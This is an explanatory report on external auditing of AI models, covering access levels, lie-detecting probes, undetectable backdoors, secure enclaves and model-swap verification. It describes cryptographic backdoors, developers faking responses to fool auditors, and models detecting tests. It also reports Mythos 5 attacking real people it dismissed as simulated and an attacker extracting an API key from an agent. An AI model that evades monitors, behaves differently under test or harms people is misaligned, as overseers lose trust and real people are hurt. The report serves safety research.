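Developers could release weights with less risk if their safeguards survived further training. Much of the research is on embedding safeguards in a finished model so deeply that removing them takes almost as much work as training the model again. So far the results have been disappointing. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), "unlearning" techniques, which are meant to delete dangerous knowledge, have been shown to hide it instead. Researchers defeated leading methods by fine-tuning models on as few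 as ten unrelated examples. Even if the knowledge is gone, a user may be able to supply it in a prompt.

Filtering the training data has worked better than earlier safeguards because the model never acquires the dangerous knowledge. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. The filtering did not measurably harm the models' abilities in other subjects. Misuse is still possible, but an attacker has to gather a large amount of specialised text and pay for the training.

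*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that a model with web access can still find harmful information that was filtered out of its training data and pass it on. A model trained without biology data might search badly, as a layperson would, but nobody seems to have tested this in large models. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, some unlearning techniques stopped models from using such harmful information, but those safeguards did not resist tampering. Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking than to biological weapons, because writing secure software requires a good deal of knowledge about how attackers break it.

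It is hard to tell which of the many proposed safeguards work best because their inventors test them against different attacks and measure success in different ways. A safeguard may look strong only because its inventors chose attacks that it could survive. *TamperBench* (2026) introduces a common test and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models.

### The gap in December 2026

The risk of a release also depends on how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap on December 3 by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model,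 Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

The gap seems to be somewhat wider in hacking. AISI found in the summer of 2026 that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. AISI cautions against assuming that open models will keep pace, because two closed models made unusually large advances in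 April 2026.

A gap of several months gives companies and governments some time to repair their software before similar abilities become available without monitoring. The gap is a drawback for auditors, because the models they can examine freely are older or weaker than the best closed ones. Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which outsiders can examine only with the developer's permission.

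## What auditors can find at each level of access

When an auditor asks to examine a closed model, the developer decides how much to show. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale to make requests for access more precise. The scale is meant for tests of dangerous abilities, such as carrying out a cyberattack, and separates three things a developer can grant: access to the model, information about it, and time.

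### Model access, information and time

With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs, but can still have much more access than an ordinary user. Charnock and colleagues would let auditors query the model before release, switch off its content filters, and test a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Auditors would also see the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This helps auditors tell whether a model was unable to do a task or avoided it.

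Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible token. If a model answers "yes" to a question once in 1,000 attempts, an auditor who sees only the text needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing that answer at least once. With log-probabilities, the auditor can read that probability from a single attempt. Charnock and colleagues' definition of grey-box access also includes fine-tuning the model on the auditor's own data, for example to stop it refusing requests.

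With white-box access, an auditor can read and change the activations while the model runs. The auditor can also compute gradients, which measure how the output would change if an input or weight changed slightly, and fine-tune the model towards any goal that can be written as a formula.

Charnock and colleagues combine these with information and time into three access levels, which they match to three standards named in the Code of Practice:

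| | Level 1 ("best practice") | Level 2 ("state of the art") adds | Level 3 ("more innovative") adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box access | Log-probabilities, fine-tuning on the auditor's data, the filters' responses | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning with the auditor's own formula, full access to filters |
| Training data | Topics that the developer excluded, and risky topics that it included | Nothing further | A detailed breakdown of the data and how the developer prepared it |
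| Product | Standing instructions and tools | Non-public settings | Design of the software around the model |
| Developer's own tests | Statements about the results | A detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | A list, with design and performance figures | Nothing further | Filter thresholds, safety training data, rules for staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
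| Suited to | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in ability | Models whose release depends on the result |

The levels describe what an auditor may look at, not how much assurance the finished audit gives. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the levels are one interpretation of a vague text.

One of METR's evaluations illustrates the row on the developer's own tests. OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This was a Level 1 disclosure, and METR had to take OpenAI's word for it. With the full transcripts, an evaluator could have checked whether a low score came from a weak model or from a badly designed test.

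Time is often the scarcest of the three. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, a quarter of the period in the Code. In a week they can run tests they already have, but they can't design new ones or rerun those that failed for technical reasons. With a longer period, though, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one the auditor tested.

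Charnock and colleagues found no public record, up to January 2026, of an outside evaluator getting white-box access to a closed model. Since then, a few evaluators have begun to work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. Developers are reluctant to go further partly because internal information can leak. For example, log-probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's architecture. Secure enclaves and similar arrangements may reduce this risk.

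### The case against relying on queries

The debate over access levels took shape with *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). Outside audits of leading closed models were then almost entirely black-box, and some companies wanted to keep it that way. In 2021, Google had told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to check an AI system, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than accessing its source code.

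Casper and colleagues point out that auditors can prove a model has a flaw by finding one harmful answer, but can't prove it has none, because there are far more possible inputs than anyone can test. Auditors have to guess which inputs to try, and they will miss failures that nobody thought to test for. A developer that knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem.

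Internal access reduces the guesswork in searching for failures. An auditor with access to gradients can calculate which changes to a prompt make a forbidden answer more likely, and repeat this until the model produces one. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that a person would be very unlikely to try. An auditor can also alter the model's activations directly. If no such change makes the model misbehave, that is better evidence of safety than a list of prompts that didn't, because some failures are easier to trigger through activations than through prompts.

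Casper and colleagues also give an example of how internal access could provide evidence that a problem is absent. An auditor wants to know whether a model tells conservative and liberal users what they want to hear. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare examples of its answers. White-box access also lets the auditor train a small program, called a probe, to identify the user's expressed politics from the model's activations. If no probe could do this, the model would be very unlikely to be adapting its answers to the user's politics. In practice, the auditor would learn only that one probe failed, and a better one might succeed.

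One of their objections, that black-box auditors can't tell whether the model or a filter blocked a harmful request, has lost some force. Auditors can tell if they are allowed to switch off the filters, as Charnock and colleagues propose. Outsiders can also use white-box methods to develop attacks on an open-weight model, then try them on closed models. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way. Casper and colleagues regard these as indirect white-box attacks. With them, an auditor can get some of the benefit of internal access without the developer's help.

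Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access is the minimum for any informative audit. It produces evidence of how the system behaves, which documents alone can't provide. The same methods work on any kind of model, and the developer exposes less than it would with deeper access. This position is compatible with the view that black-box access is insufficient, and the more practical question is which audits need more.

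In a 2025 experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues set up an auditing game in which teams examined a language model with a hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and training data uncovered the objective, while the team that could only query the model through an online interface did not. This early evidence fits the argument of Casper and colleagues, but it comes from a single contest, and the successful team had both the weights and the data. If that team found the objective by searching the training data, the result supports access to data more than access to weights.

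### Three audits with varying resources

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues tested more systematically how much an audit improves when the auditor gets more access, data or computing power, and whether one of these can replace another.

In Goyal and colleagues' experiments, the auditor is a probe, a small neural network that receives information from the model under audit and gives a verdict. Access ranges from the model's final output, through its numerical confidence in that output, to the activations of its hidden layers (those between input and output). "Data" is the number of queries or transcripts, and "compute" is the number of weights in the probe. For each combination of access, data and compute, they trained the probe 64 times from different random starting points, then measured how well it did on cases not used in training.

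The first audit concerned fairness. Imagine a model that approves 60 per cent of loan applicants from one group and 45 per cent from another. Its fairness gap is 0.15. In general, for a model f and two groups A = 0 and A = 1, the gap is

Δ = | E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0] |

where E stands for the average over all applicants x in the group. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with different gaps and had the probe estimate each gap from 4 to 100 queries. They scored it by its mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimate and the true gap.

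More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, but more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small effect of access makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain everything the auditor needs. The main problem is having too few of them.

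In the second audit, the developer sometimes cheated by returning the model's response to a different applicant from the one the auditor had asked about. It chose a similar applicant for whom the model gave the opposite decision. A company could do this to make an unfair model look fair. The probe's task was to identify the genuine responses, across 1,500 small models.

For this audit and the next, Goyal and colleagues used a score called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A probe that guesses scores 0.50 and a perfect one scores 1.

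With only the model's yes-or-no decisions, the probe scored about 0.50, no matter how many queries the auditor made or how large the probe was. Either decision is plausible for most applicants, so an auditor can't detect a swap from the decision alone without already knowing how the model works. On average, adding the model's numerical confidence raised the score by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input by another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input probably helped because it retains details of the applicant that later layers discard, and after a swap those details did not match the applicant in the query.

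These gains bring the average score to about 0.69, so even full access to the activations did not make detection reliable in every case. The simulated developer also passed on real activations, although they came from the wrong applicant. Inventing activations to match the right applicant would take more effort, but the auditor would need a more sophisticated probe to detect it.

### How much data one hidden layer is worth

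The third audit used real language models: Mistral (24 billion weights), Gemma (27 billion), Llama (70 billion) and Qwen (72 billion). Each model judged whether simple statements were true or false, and in some conversations its instructions were to deceive the user. Goyal and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and otherwise judged the statement correctly. The probe's input included the question and the answer, but not the instructions.

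These are the average AUROC scores, with the figure for the weakest combination calculated from the reported gain:

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts therefore did slightly better than an auditor with thirty times as many transcripts and no hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues call this kind of trade-off between resources an "exchange rate" and draw it as a contour line through all the combinations of access and data that give the same score. If the line runs from much access and little data to little access and much data, an auditor can substitute one for the other. If more data never makes up for a missing layer, there is no exchange rate.

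Most of the benefit came from the hidden layer nearest the output, which added 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when the auditor had 3,000 transcripts. At least for this task, a developer reluctant to give auditors access to the whole model might therefore share only that layer and lose little of the audit's value.

The benefit of greater access varied between models, however. Using only the text of the answers, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. Full access added 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model for which more transcripts could make up for missing hidden layers. A regulator that based its access rules on Gemma's results would give auditors of Mistral too little access.

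A high score on such a test can also be misleading if lies are rare, as they may be in daily use. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of lies and wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest answers, which corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.90. If one answer in a thousand is a lie, the detector will raise more than 100 false alarms for every lie it catches.

The scores fell sharply when Goyal and colleagues tried the same probes on three other kinds of lie. The model either falsely denied knowing the answer to a question from a user with harmful intentions, gave such a user a different answer from its usual one, or claimed the opposite of what it normally says about itself. With full access and all the data, the average score dropped from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. When the model changed its answer for a user with harmful intentions, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored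 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing.

More transcripts usually made this worse, and more access also made it worse for some kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probe may have learned to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive instead of the lie itself. More examples of the same kind would then tune it more closely to those traces. This is a serious problem for auditors, because they can train a probe only on lies they already know about, but most need to catch the ones they don't.

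Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules for audits should specify access, data and compute together, according to what the audit is meant to find. This is sensible for fairness audits, which would lose little if a company offered more queries instead of access to its model's activations. For most other purposes, nobody has yet measured how far more data or compute can make up for less access. Measuring this requires a researcher who has every level of access and already knows the correct answers, which in practice means working with open-weight models.

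Their results also don't settle the dispute that Casper and colleagues began. The experiments gave auditors access to activations but not to gradients, fine-tuning or training data, which would matter most for finding dormant abilities or unusual prompts that break a model's safeguards. A different type of probe might also do better with the same resources, so the scores are a lower bound on what auditors can achieve.

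### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Some flaws may stay hidden even from an auditor who has the whole model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for certain kinds of model, under standard cryptographic assumptions. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company builds in a backdoor, so that an applicant who changes the last few digits of the requested amount in the right way always gets the loan. It then sells this service to applicants.

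More formally, honest training produces a model h that answers 1 or −1. The dishonest company produces a model h̃ together with a secret key. For any input x, someone with the key can calculate a slightly different input x′ for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish h̃ from h. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

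Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest developer can add such a backdoor to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, and hide it from auditors with black-box access. The method uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can easily check. The altered model checks whether the input contains a valid signature and, if so, changes its answer. Auditors would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, so ordinary testing won't reveal the backdoor, however many queries they make.

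The proof for white-box access covers far fewer models. It applies to random Fourier features, a method in which the developer draws many numbers at random and then trains only the part of the model that combines the results. The dishonest developer uses the correct algorithm and data, but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. An auditor who sees the weights, the training data and the random numbers still can't find the pattern efficiently, as long as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar proof for simple networks with one hidden layer, based on a different hard problem.

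The white-box proof does not cover large language models, because they have many layers and their developers train all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether similar backdoors are possible with other popular training methods. Their result means that inspecting the weights and finding no backdoor can't serve as a general guarantee that none exists, even when the auditor has unlimited access. It doesn't show that any company has planted one.

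*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) showed that one common type of backdoor can't be hidden this well. In this attack, an outsider slips corrupted examples into the training data, and the model has to learn the secret trigger from their labels. A defender with the same number of examples can repeat the training and learn any trigger the model can, so a trigger that is too hard for the defender is also too hard for the model, and the attack fails. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attack and the defence both succeeded when the trigger was simple, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

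This is of limited help to auditors, because the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and an auditor who doesn't know whether a backdoor exists is unlikely to have any. A developer that plants a backdoor in its own model doesn't have to rely on labels, because it also controls the weights and the random numbers.

An auditor could sometimes prevent or disable a backdoor without finding it. If outsiders supply the random numbers used in training and the developer proves that it used them, the developer can't insert a backdoor that depends on tampering with those numbers. But producing the proof takes much more computation than the training itself, and everyone must agree on the training method in advance. Users can also add random noise to each input to disrupt the trigger, although a developer that knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that still works.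 Training the model a little further may not remove a backdoor either, because the signature-based backdoors can survive it.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes another approach that needs only black-box access. It relies on structure in the correct answers. If the answers follow a linear rule, for example, a user can add a random number r to the input x, ask the model about x + r and about r, and subtract the second answer from the first. The model never receives x itself, so a trigger hidden in x has no effect. Few questions that people ask a chatbot have answers with this kind of structure.

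### Models that suspect a test

Every audit that tests behaviour relies on the assumption that the model will act the same way after the audit, which is becoming harder to defend. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) presents evidence that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

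A model might raise the possibility that it is being tested and then do exactly what it would have done anyway, so the 96 per cent figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently in those runs, or that it was sure it was being tested. To find out whether the suspicion changed its behaviour, auditors would have to compare runs with and without it. Only about 20 out of 500 runs would be without it, and those might be unusual in other ways.

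Anthropic's own figures come closer to measuring an effect. The company examined transcripts from its audits with tools that read the model's internal state, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that signs of test awareness were connected to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post that reports these figures, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The awareness could have made the model more cautious, less cautious, or different in some way that doesn't matter for safety.

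If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a low rate of deception in an audit makes the model look safer than it is. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deception, raised this concern about the low rates it measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness as one reason why testing a finished model shortly before release isn't enough.

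Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret. In July 2026, during an AISI hacking evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. They found that the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because a model that wrongly dismisses real people as simulated can harm them.

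Auditors can therefore rely more on the failures they find than on the absence of failures. White-box access might narrow this difference. An auditor who can change activations could try to suppress those that seem to represent the model's awareness of being tested, then see whether the model behaves worse. This would work only if the auditor had identified the right activations.

### Activations without a known meaning

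That condition is hard to meet because researchers still understand activations poorly. Even Casper and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that methods for finding concepts inside a model were imperfect. Researchers had worked out in detail how networks perform some simple tasks, but extending this to whole models remained an open problem.

A successful probe for lying shows only that some pattern in the activations goes together with lying in the examples the researchers used. The pattern may not represent lying, as Goyal and colleagues' results on unfamiliar lies demonstrate, and it may not affect what the model says. When a probe detects no lies, an auditor learns little unless someone has tested the probe on similar lies.

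Internal measurements are still useful as leads. If a probe gives a strong signal on a particular group of answers, the auditor can look at those first, repeat the questions in different forms, and search the training data for a cause. The conclusion then depends on evidence that other people can check. This is a reason to give auditors several kinds of access at once, since evidence from one can help confirm evidence from another.

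Future models may be harder to audit than current ones. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, nonprofits and universities about five sources of evidence, including behaviour, written reasoning and internal activations. They concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers act to preserve them. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of this erosion was faster than they had expected. An access agreement that gives auditors enough evidence about this year's model may not give them enough about the next one.

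## Giving auditors access without letting the model leak

Developers withhold deeper access largely because they fear theft of a model's weights, or of details about its architecture or training that could help a rival build a similar model. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers copies of its LLaMA model, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites this as an example of accidental exposure.

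Auditors also need secrecy, because test questions that reach the developer may end up in its model's training data, on purpose or by accident, and make the score unreliable. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which Xu and colleagues found strong signs of leaked test questions in about half of the 31 models they examined. Developers often promise by contract not to store an auditor's prompts, but the auditor can't easily check whether they comply. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that most work on deeper access has focused on the developer's secrets and overlooked the auditor's.

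### Interfaces, supervised visits and shared facilities

In the weakest arrangement, the auditor queries the model over the internet through a special interface, as a customer would, but with higher usage limits and perhaps without the content filters. The weights stay with the company, but the company receives every prompt in readable form. Someone who steals the auditor's login gets the same access and could collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model, a process called distillation. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a more controlled version, in which researchers propose their questions remotely through PySyft, an open-source program from the nonprofit OpenMined.

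Auditors can examine a model more deeply when they work under supervision on the company's premises. They inspect weights or activations on a machine that blocks exports, and the company logs each session. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, discuss such visits alongside enclaves and confidentiality agreements. On-site work protects the weights well but does little to protect the auditor, whose tests run on the developer's computers.

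A shared secure facility could protect both the developer's secrets and the auditor's. A neutral body, such as a government institute, would run computers with no outside connection, and each side would bring its secrets there. But the developer would have to let the weights leave its premises, and both sides would have to trust the people who run the facility.

A secure enclave moves most of that trust from people to a processor.

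### How an enclave runs a test

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and encrypts the enclave's memory so the machine's owner can't read it.

Trask and colleagues build a test on this as follows:

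1. One side rents a suitable machine and starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special rights.
2. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs a report of all the hashes, which is the remote attestation.
3. Each side compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to. It also sends a random number for the chip to include in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
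4. The developer encrypts its weights and the code that runs the model. The auditor encrypts its prompts and scoring code. Both send them over a channel that only the attested enclave can decrypt.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out passages that contain trade secrets, and a program then checks that the hidden passages use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
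6. Once both sides approve, the test runs. The enclave releases the agreed result to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

An auditor can use a hash to check that the enclave is running the same software as before, but not to learn what that software does. The source code therefore has to be public, and anyone who builds it has to get exactly the same file.

### Where enclaves have failed

Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which certifies the keys and writes low-level software that outsiders can't inspect. They also have to assume that the manufacturer won't conspire with the cloud company that owns the machine.

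Researchers have extracted secrets from earlier generations of these chips by measuring side effects of a computation, such as how long it takes, or by making the chip malfunction. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, suggests that finding such weaknesses helped enclaves on ordinary processors mature. It warns that large clusters of AI processors could leak information in new ways, for instance through the timing of messages between processors.

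Mistakes in the surrounding software may be a more common problem. Meta uses enclaves for AI features in WhatsApp, such as message summaries, so that the company itself can't read the messages. Trail of Bits audited this system and found 28 issues (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). Eight were high-severity and could have let attackers bypass the privacy guarantees. In some cases the enclave loaded material after the hardware had measured the software, so the attestation did not cover it. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, considers the technology very difficult to use securely and says there is a lack of mature software for tying the release of secrets to attestation.

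The last weak point is the result, which can leak information about the model. An average score takes up only a few bytes. But if one layer outputs 8,000 two-byte numbers per token, its activations for 1,000 tokens take up 16 million bytes, and enough activations could help someone reconstruct part of the model. The hardware will release whatever the two sides approved, so they have to work out beforehand how much the result would reveal.

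### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) tried this kind of test in 2024, on an NVIDIA H100 processor in Microsoft's cloud. They used public substitutes for the material that Anthropic and the institute would want to keep secret. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a dataset of biology questions, stood in for the institute's confidential tests.

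Each side also supplied a mock version of its material with invented contents. A researcher used the mocks to write the test, and both organisations then reviewed and approved the code. The process took 28 minutes 3 seconds with everyone on one call, but moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute 11 seconds of that. The researcher could see GPT-2's full architecture, which a developer would want to hide in a real audit. The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and run it in an enclave. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot did not reach its main goal of protecting real secrets.

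In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced two trials that did involve real secrets. Both tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google doesn't publish. In one, the nonprofit AVERI used prompts that the benchmark developer MLCommons had never run on any model. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. In the other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts to find out whether the model would produce content that is harmful in Singapore.

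Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, state that Google could not see the prompts and the evaluators could not see the weights. The technical report by Trask, Messing and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, makes the claim about the prompts look less certain. Some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary and would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all of the code. Google's own service signed and checked the attestation reports, and outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical copy. The machine was also in Google's cloud. Nothing suggests that Google read the prompts, but AVERI had to trust the company more than an ideal enclave would require.

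The trials also ran the model on a single processor with 80 GB of memory, which is far too little for the largest models. Trask and colleagues name clusters of enclaves as the next step. Their report shows that the test ran but gives no scores, so readers can't tell how safe the model was. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations to inform voluntary standards.

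### The price in time and depth

Enclaves on AI processors now typically slow ordinary use of a model by only 5 to 7 per cent. Enclaves on ordinary processors are far less practical. A prototype in *Attestable Audits* (2025) ran safety tests in one at 21.7 times the cost of running them on an AI processor without an enclave.

Looking inside the model takes longer. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, read the activations of GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights, on eight NVIDIA H200 processors. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that the enclave made this about 33 per cent slower. They work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave service, but they explain the result in detail. Software normally records the instructions for producing one token and replays them for the next. Replaying skips the code that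 copies out the activations, so the auditor has to turn it off. The main processor then exchanges many more messages with the AI processors, and the enclave encrypts all of them.

Inspection slows a job much more than the enclave does. In McCann-Sayles and Verma's raw timings, a job that normally takes 0.45 seconds takes 1.57 seconds when the auditor reads the activations, and 2.17 seconds when the auditor does so inside an enclave. They expect better software to recover some of the lost time by turning off the shortcut only for the layers under inspection.

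Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now delay double-blind tests more than computing does. When evaluators get only a week with a model before its release, a few days of paperwork can use up much of that time. Anthropic writes in a post on what it calls confidential inference that it is developing similar technology, partly to protect its weights from theft. If developers adopt enclaves for their own products, auditors may not have to negotiate a new set-up each time.

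Prior approval also makes an audit less flexible. Good auditors follow up on strange answers, but in an enclave each new piece of code may need another review by both sides. A developer that never sees the questions can't point out faulty ones. Outsiders can't check the test or the model, so they have to rely on the auditor's reputation.

Enclaves could still make audits deeper overall if developers then allow inspections they now refuse. Charnock and colleagues suggest that white-box access may be suitable where privacy-preserving tools can support it. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an interface that would give auditors measurements from inside the model without the raw weights and limit how much information could leave. It describes the enclaves as ready for production, but developers and auditors would still have to build and test the interface. *The 2026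 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise finds that the secure infrastructure in use falls short of what is possible.

### Two attacks on METR

Thieves who can't get into an AI company may target its auditors instead. In August 2026, METR (2026) described two incidents from earlier in the year.

In March, one of METR's researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine, through an app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app turned off the login without warning and left the machine open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and asked one of the agents for its API key, the password that programs use to reach a model. Over three weeks, the attacker used up about $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations often cause heavy use and odd error messages.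 The key gave access only to public models.

In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to advanced models. The hackers used AI agents to search its systems for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving up passwords. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database of unpublished results through its public website, and the database mistakenly included some output from sensitive models. The hackers probed that part of the site, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw. An independent researcher found and reported it.

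METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either case. An enclave would not have prevented these incidents, because the keys and transcripts involved were on METR's own systems. METR has since separated its public websites from its internal ones, hired a head of security and set up alerts for unusual use of its keys.

### The RUSI taskforce's proposals

Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for a taskforce of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with funding from Google. They drew on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators and other organisations. Their main tool is a matrix that rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of risk. Permission to change a model's weights is rated the most dangerous. Plain querying is among the safest, but is still rated medium for theft because of distillation.

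For each risk they recommend technical, procedural and contractual controls, including these:

| Risk | Technical | Procedural | Contractual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Enclaves; machines that block exports | Staff screening; session logs | Duty to destroy data |
| Stolen credentials | Hardware security keys; minimal permissions | Training; alerts for unusual use | Duty to report breaches; security check before access |
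| Access that outlasts the audit | Logins that expire automatically | Checklists for ending access | Fixed end date |

The developer would be responsible for the technical controls, and both sides would share responsibility for most of the others. Hurel and colleagues also want the field to agree on names for levels of access, set common standards for granting and revoking it, and share information about incidents. They describe their ratings as indicative, since companies disclose few incidents and some of the threats are still hypothetical. Evidence like METR's account could improve the matrix.

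Session logs and reviews of query patterns help a developer spot a thief, but they can also show the developer what the auditor is testing, which the auditor needs to keep secret. The security check before access might well have missed the problem behind the March theft, because METR already held a common security certification and the theft began on a machine outside its systems. A strict check could also leave the work to a few large organisations, because smaller evaluators may be unable to afford the specialists that METR has hired since.

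## Proving that the audited model is the one in use

Auditing a model's weights doesn't prove that the public is using that model, because the developer may run different weights for its customers. The obvious motive is to save money, and Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) warn in *zkGPT* that providers may use smaller models to cut costs and deceive their users about it. Others could also make the swap. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions routing services, which pass a customer's question to one of several models, and attackers who tamper with the answers.

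Users can't reliably tell from the answers whether a model has been swapped, since cheaper models write fluently too. Auditors can't tell whether the model they are testing is the one customers get. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers in May, describes proof of which version is running as technically feasible and commercially useful. Such proof would also help developers notice if an insider had tampered with their models.

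### From a commitment to a proof

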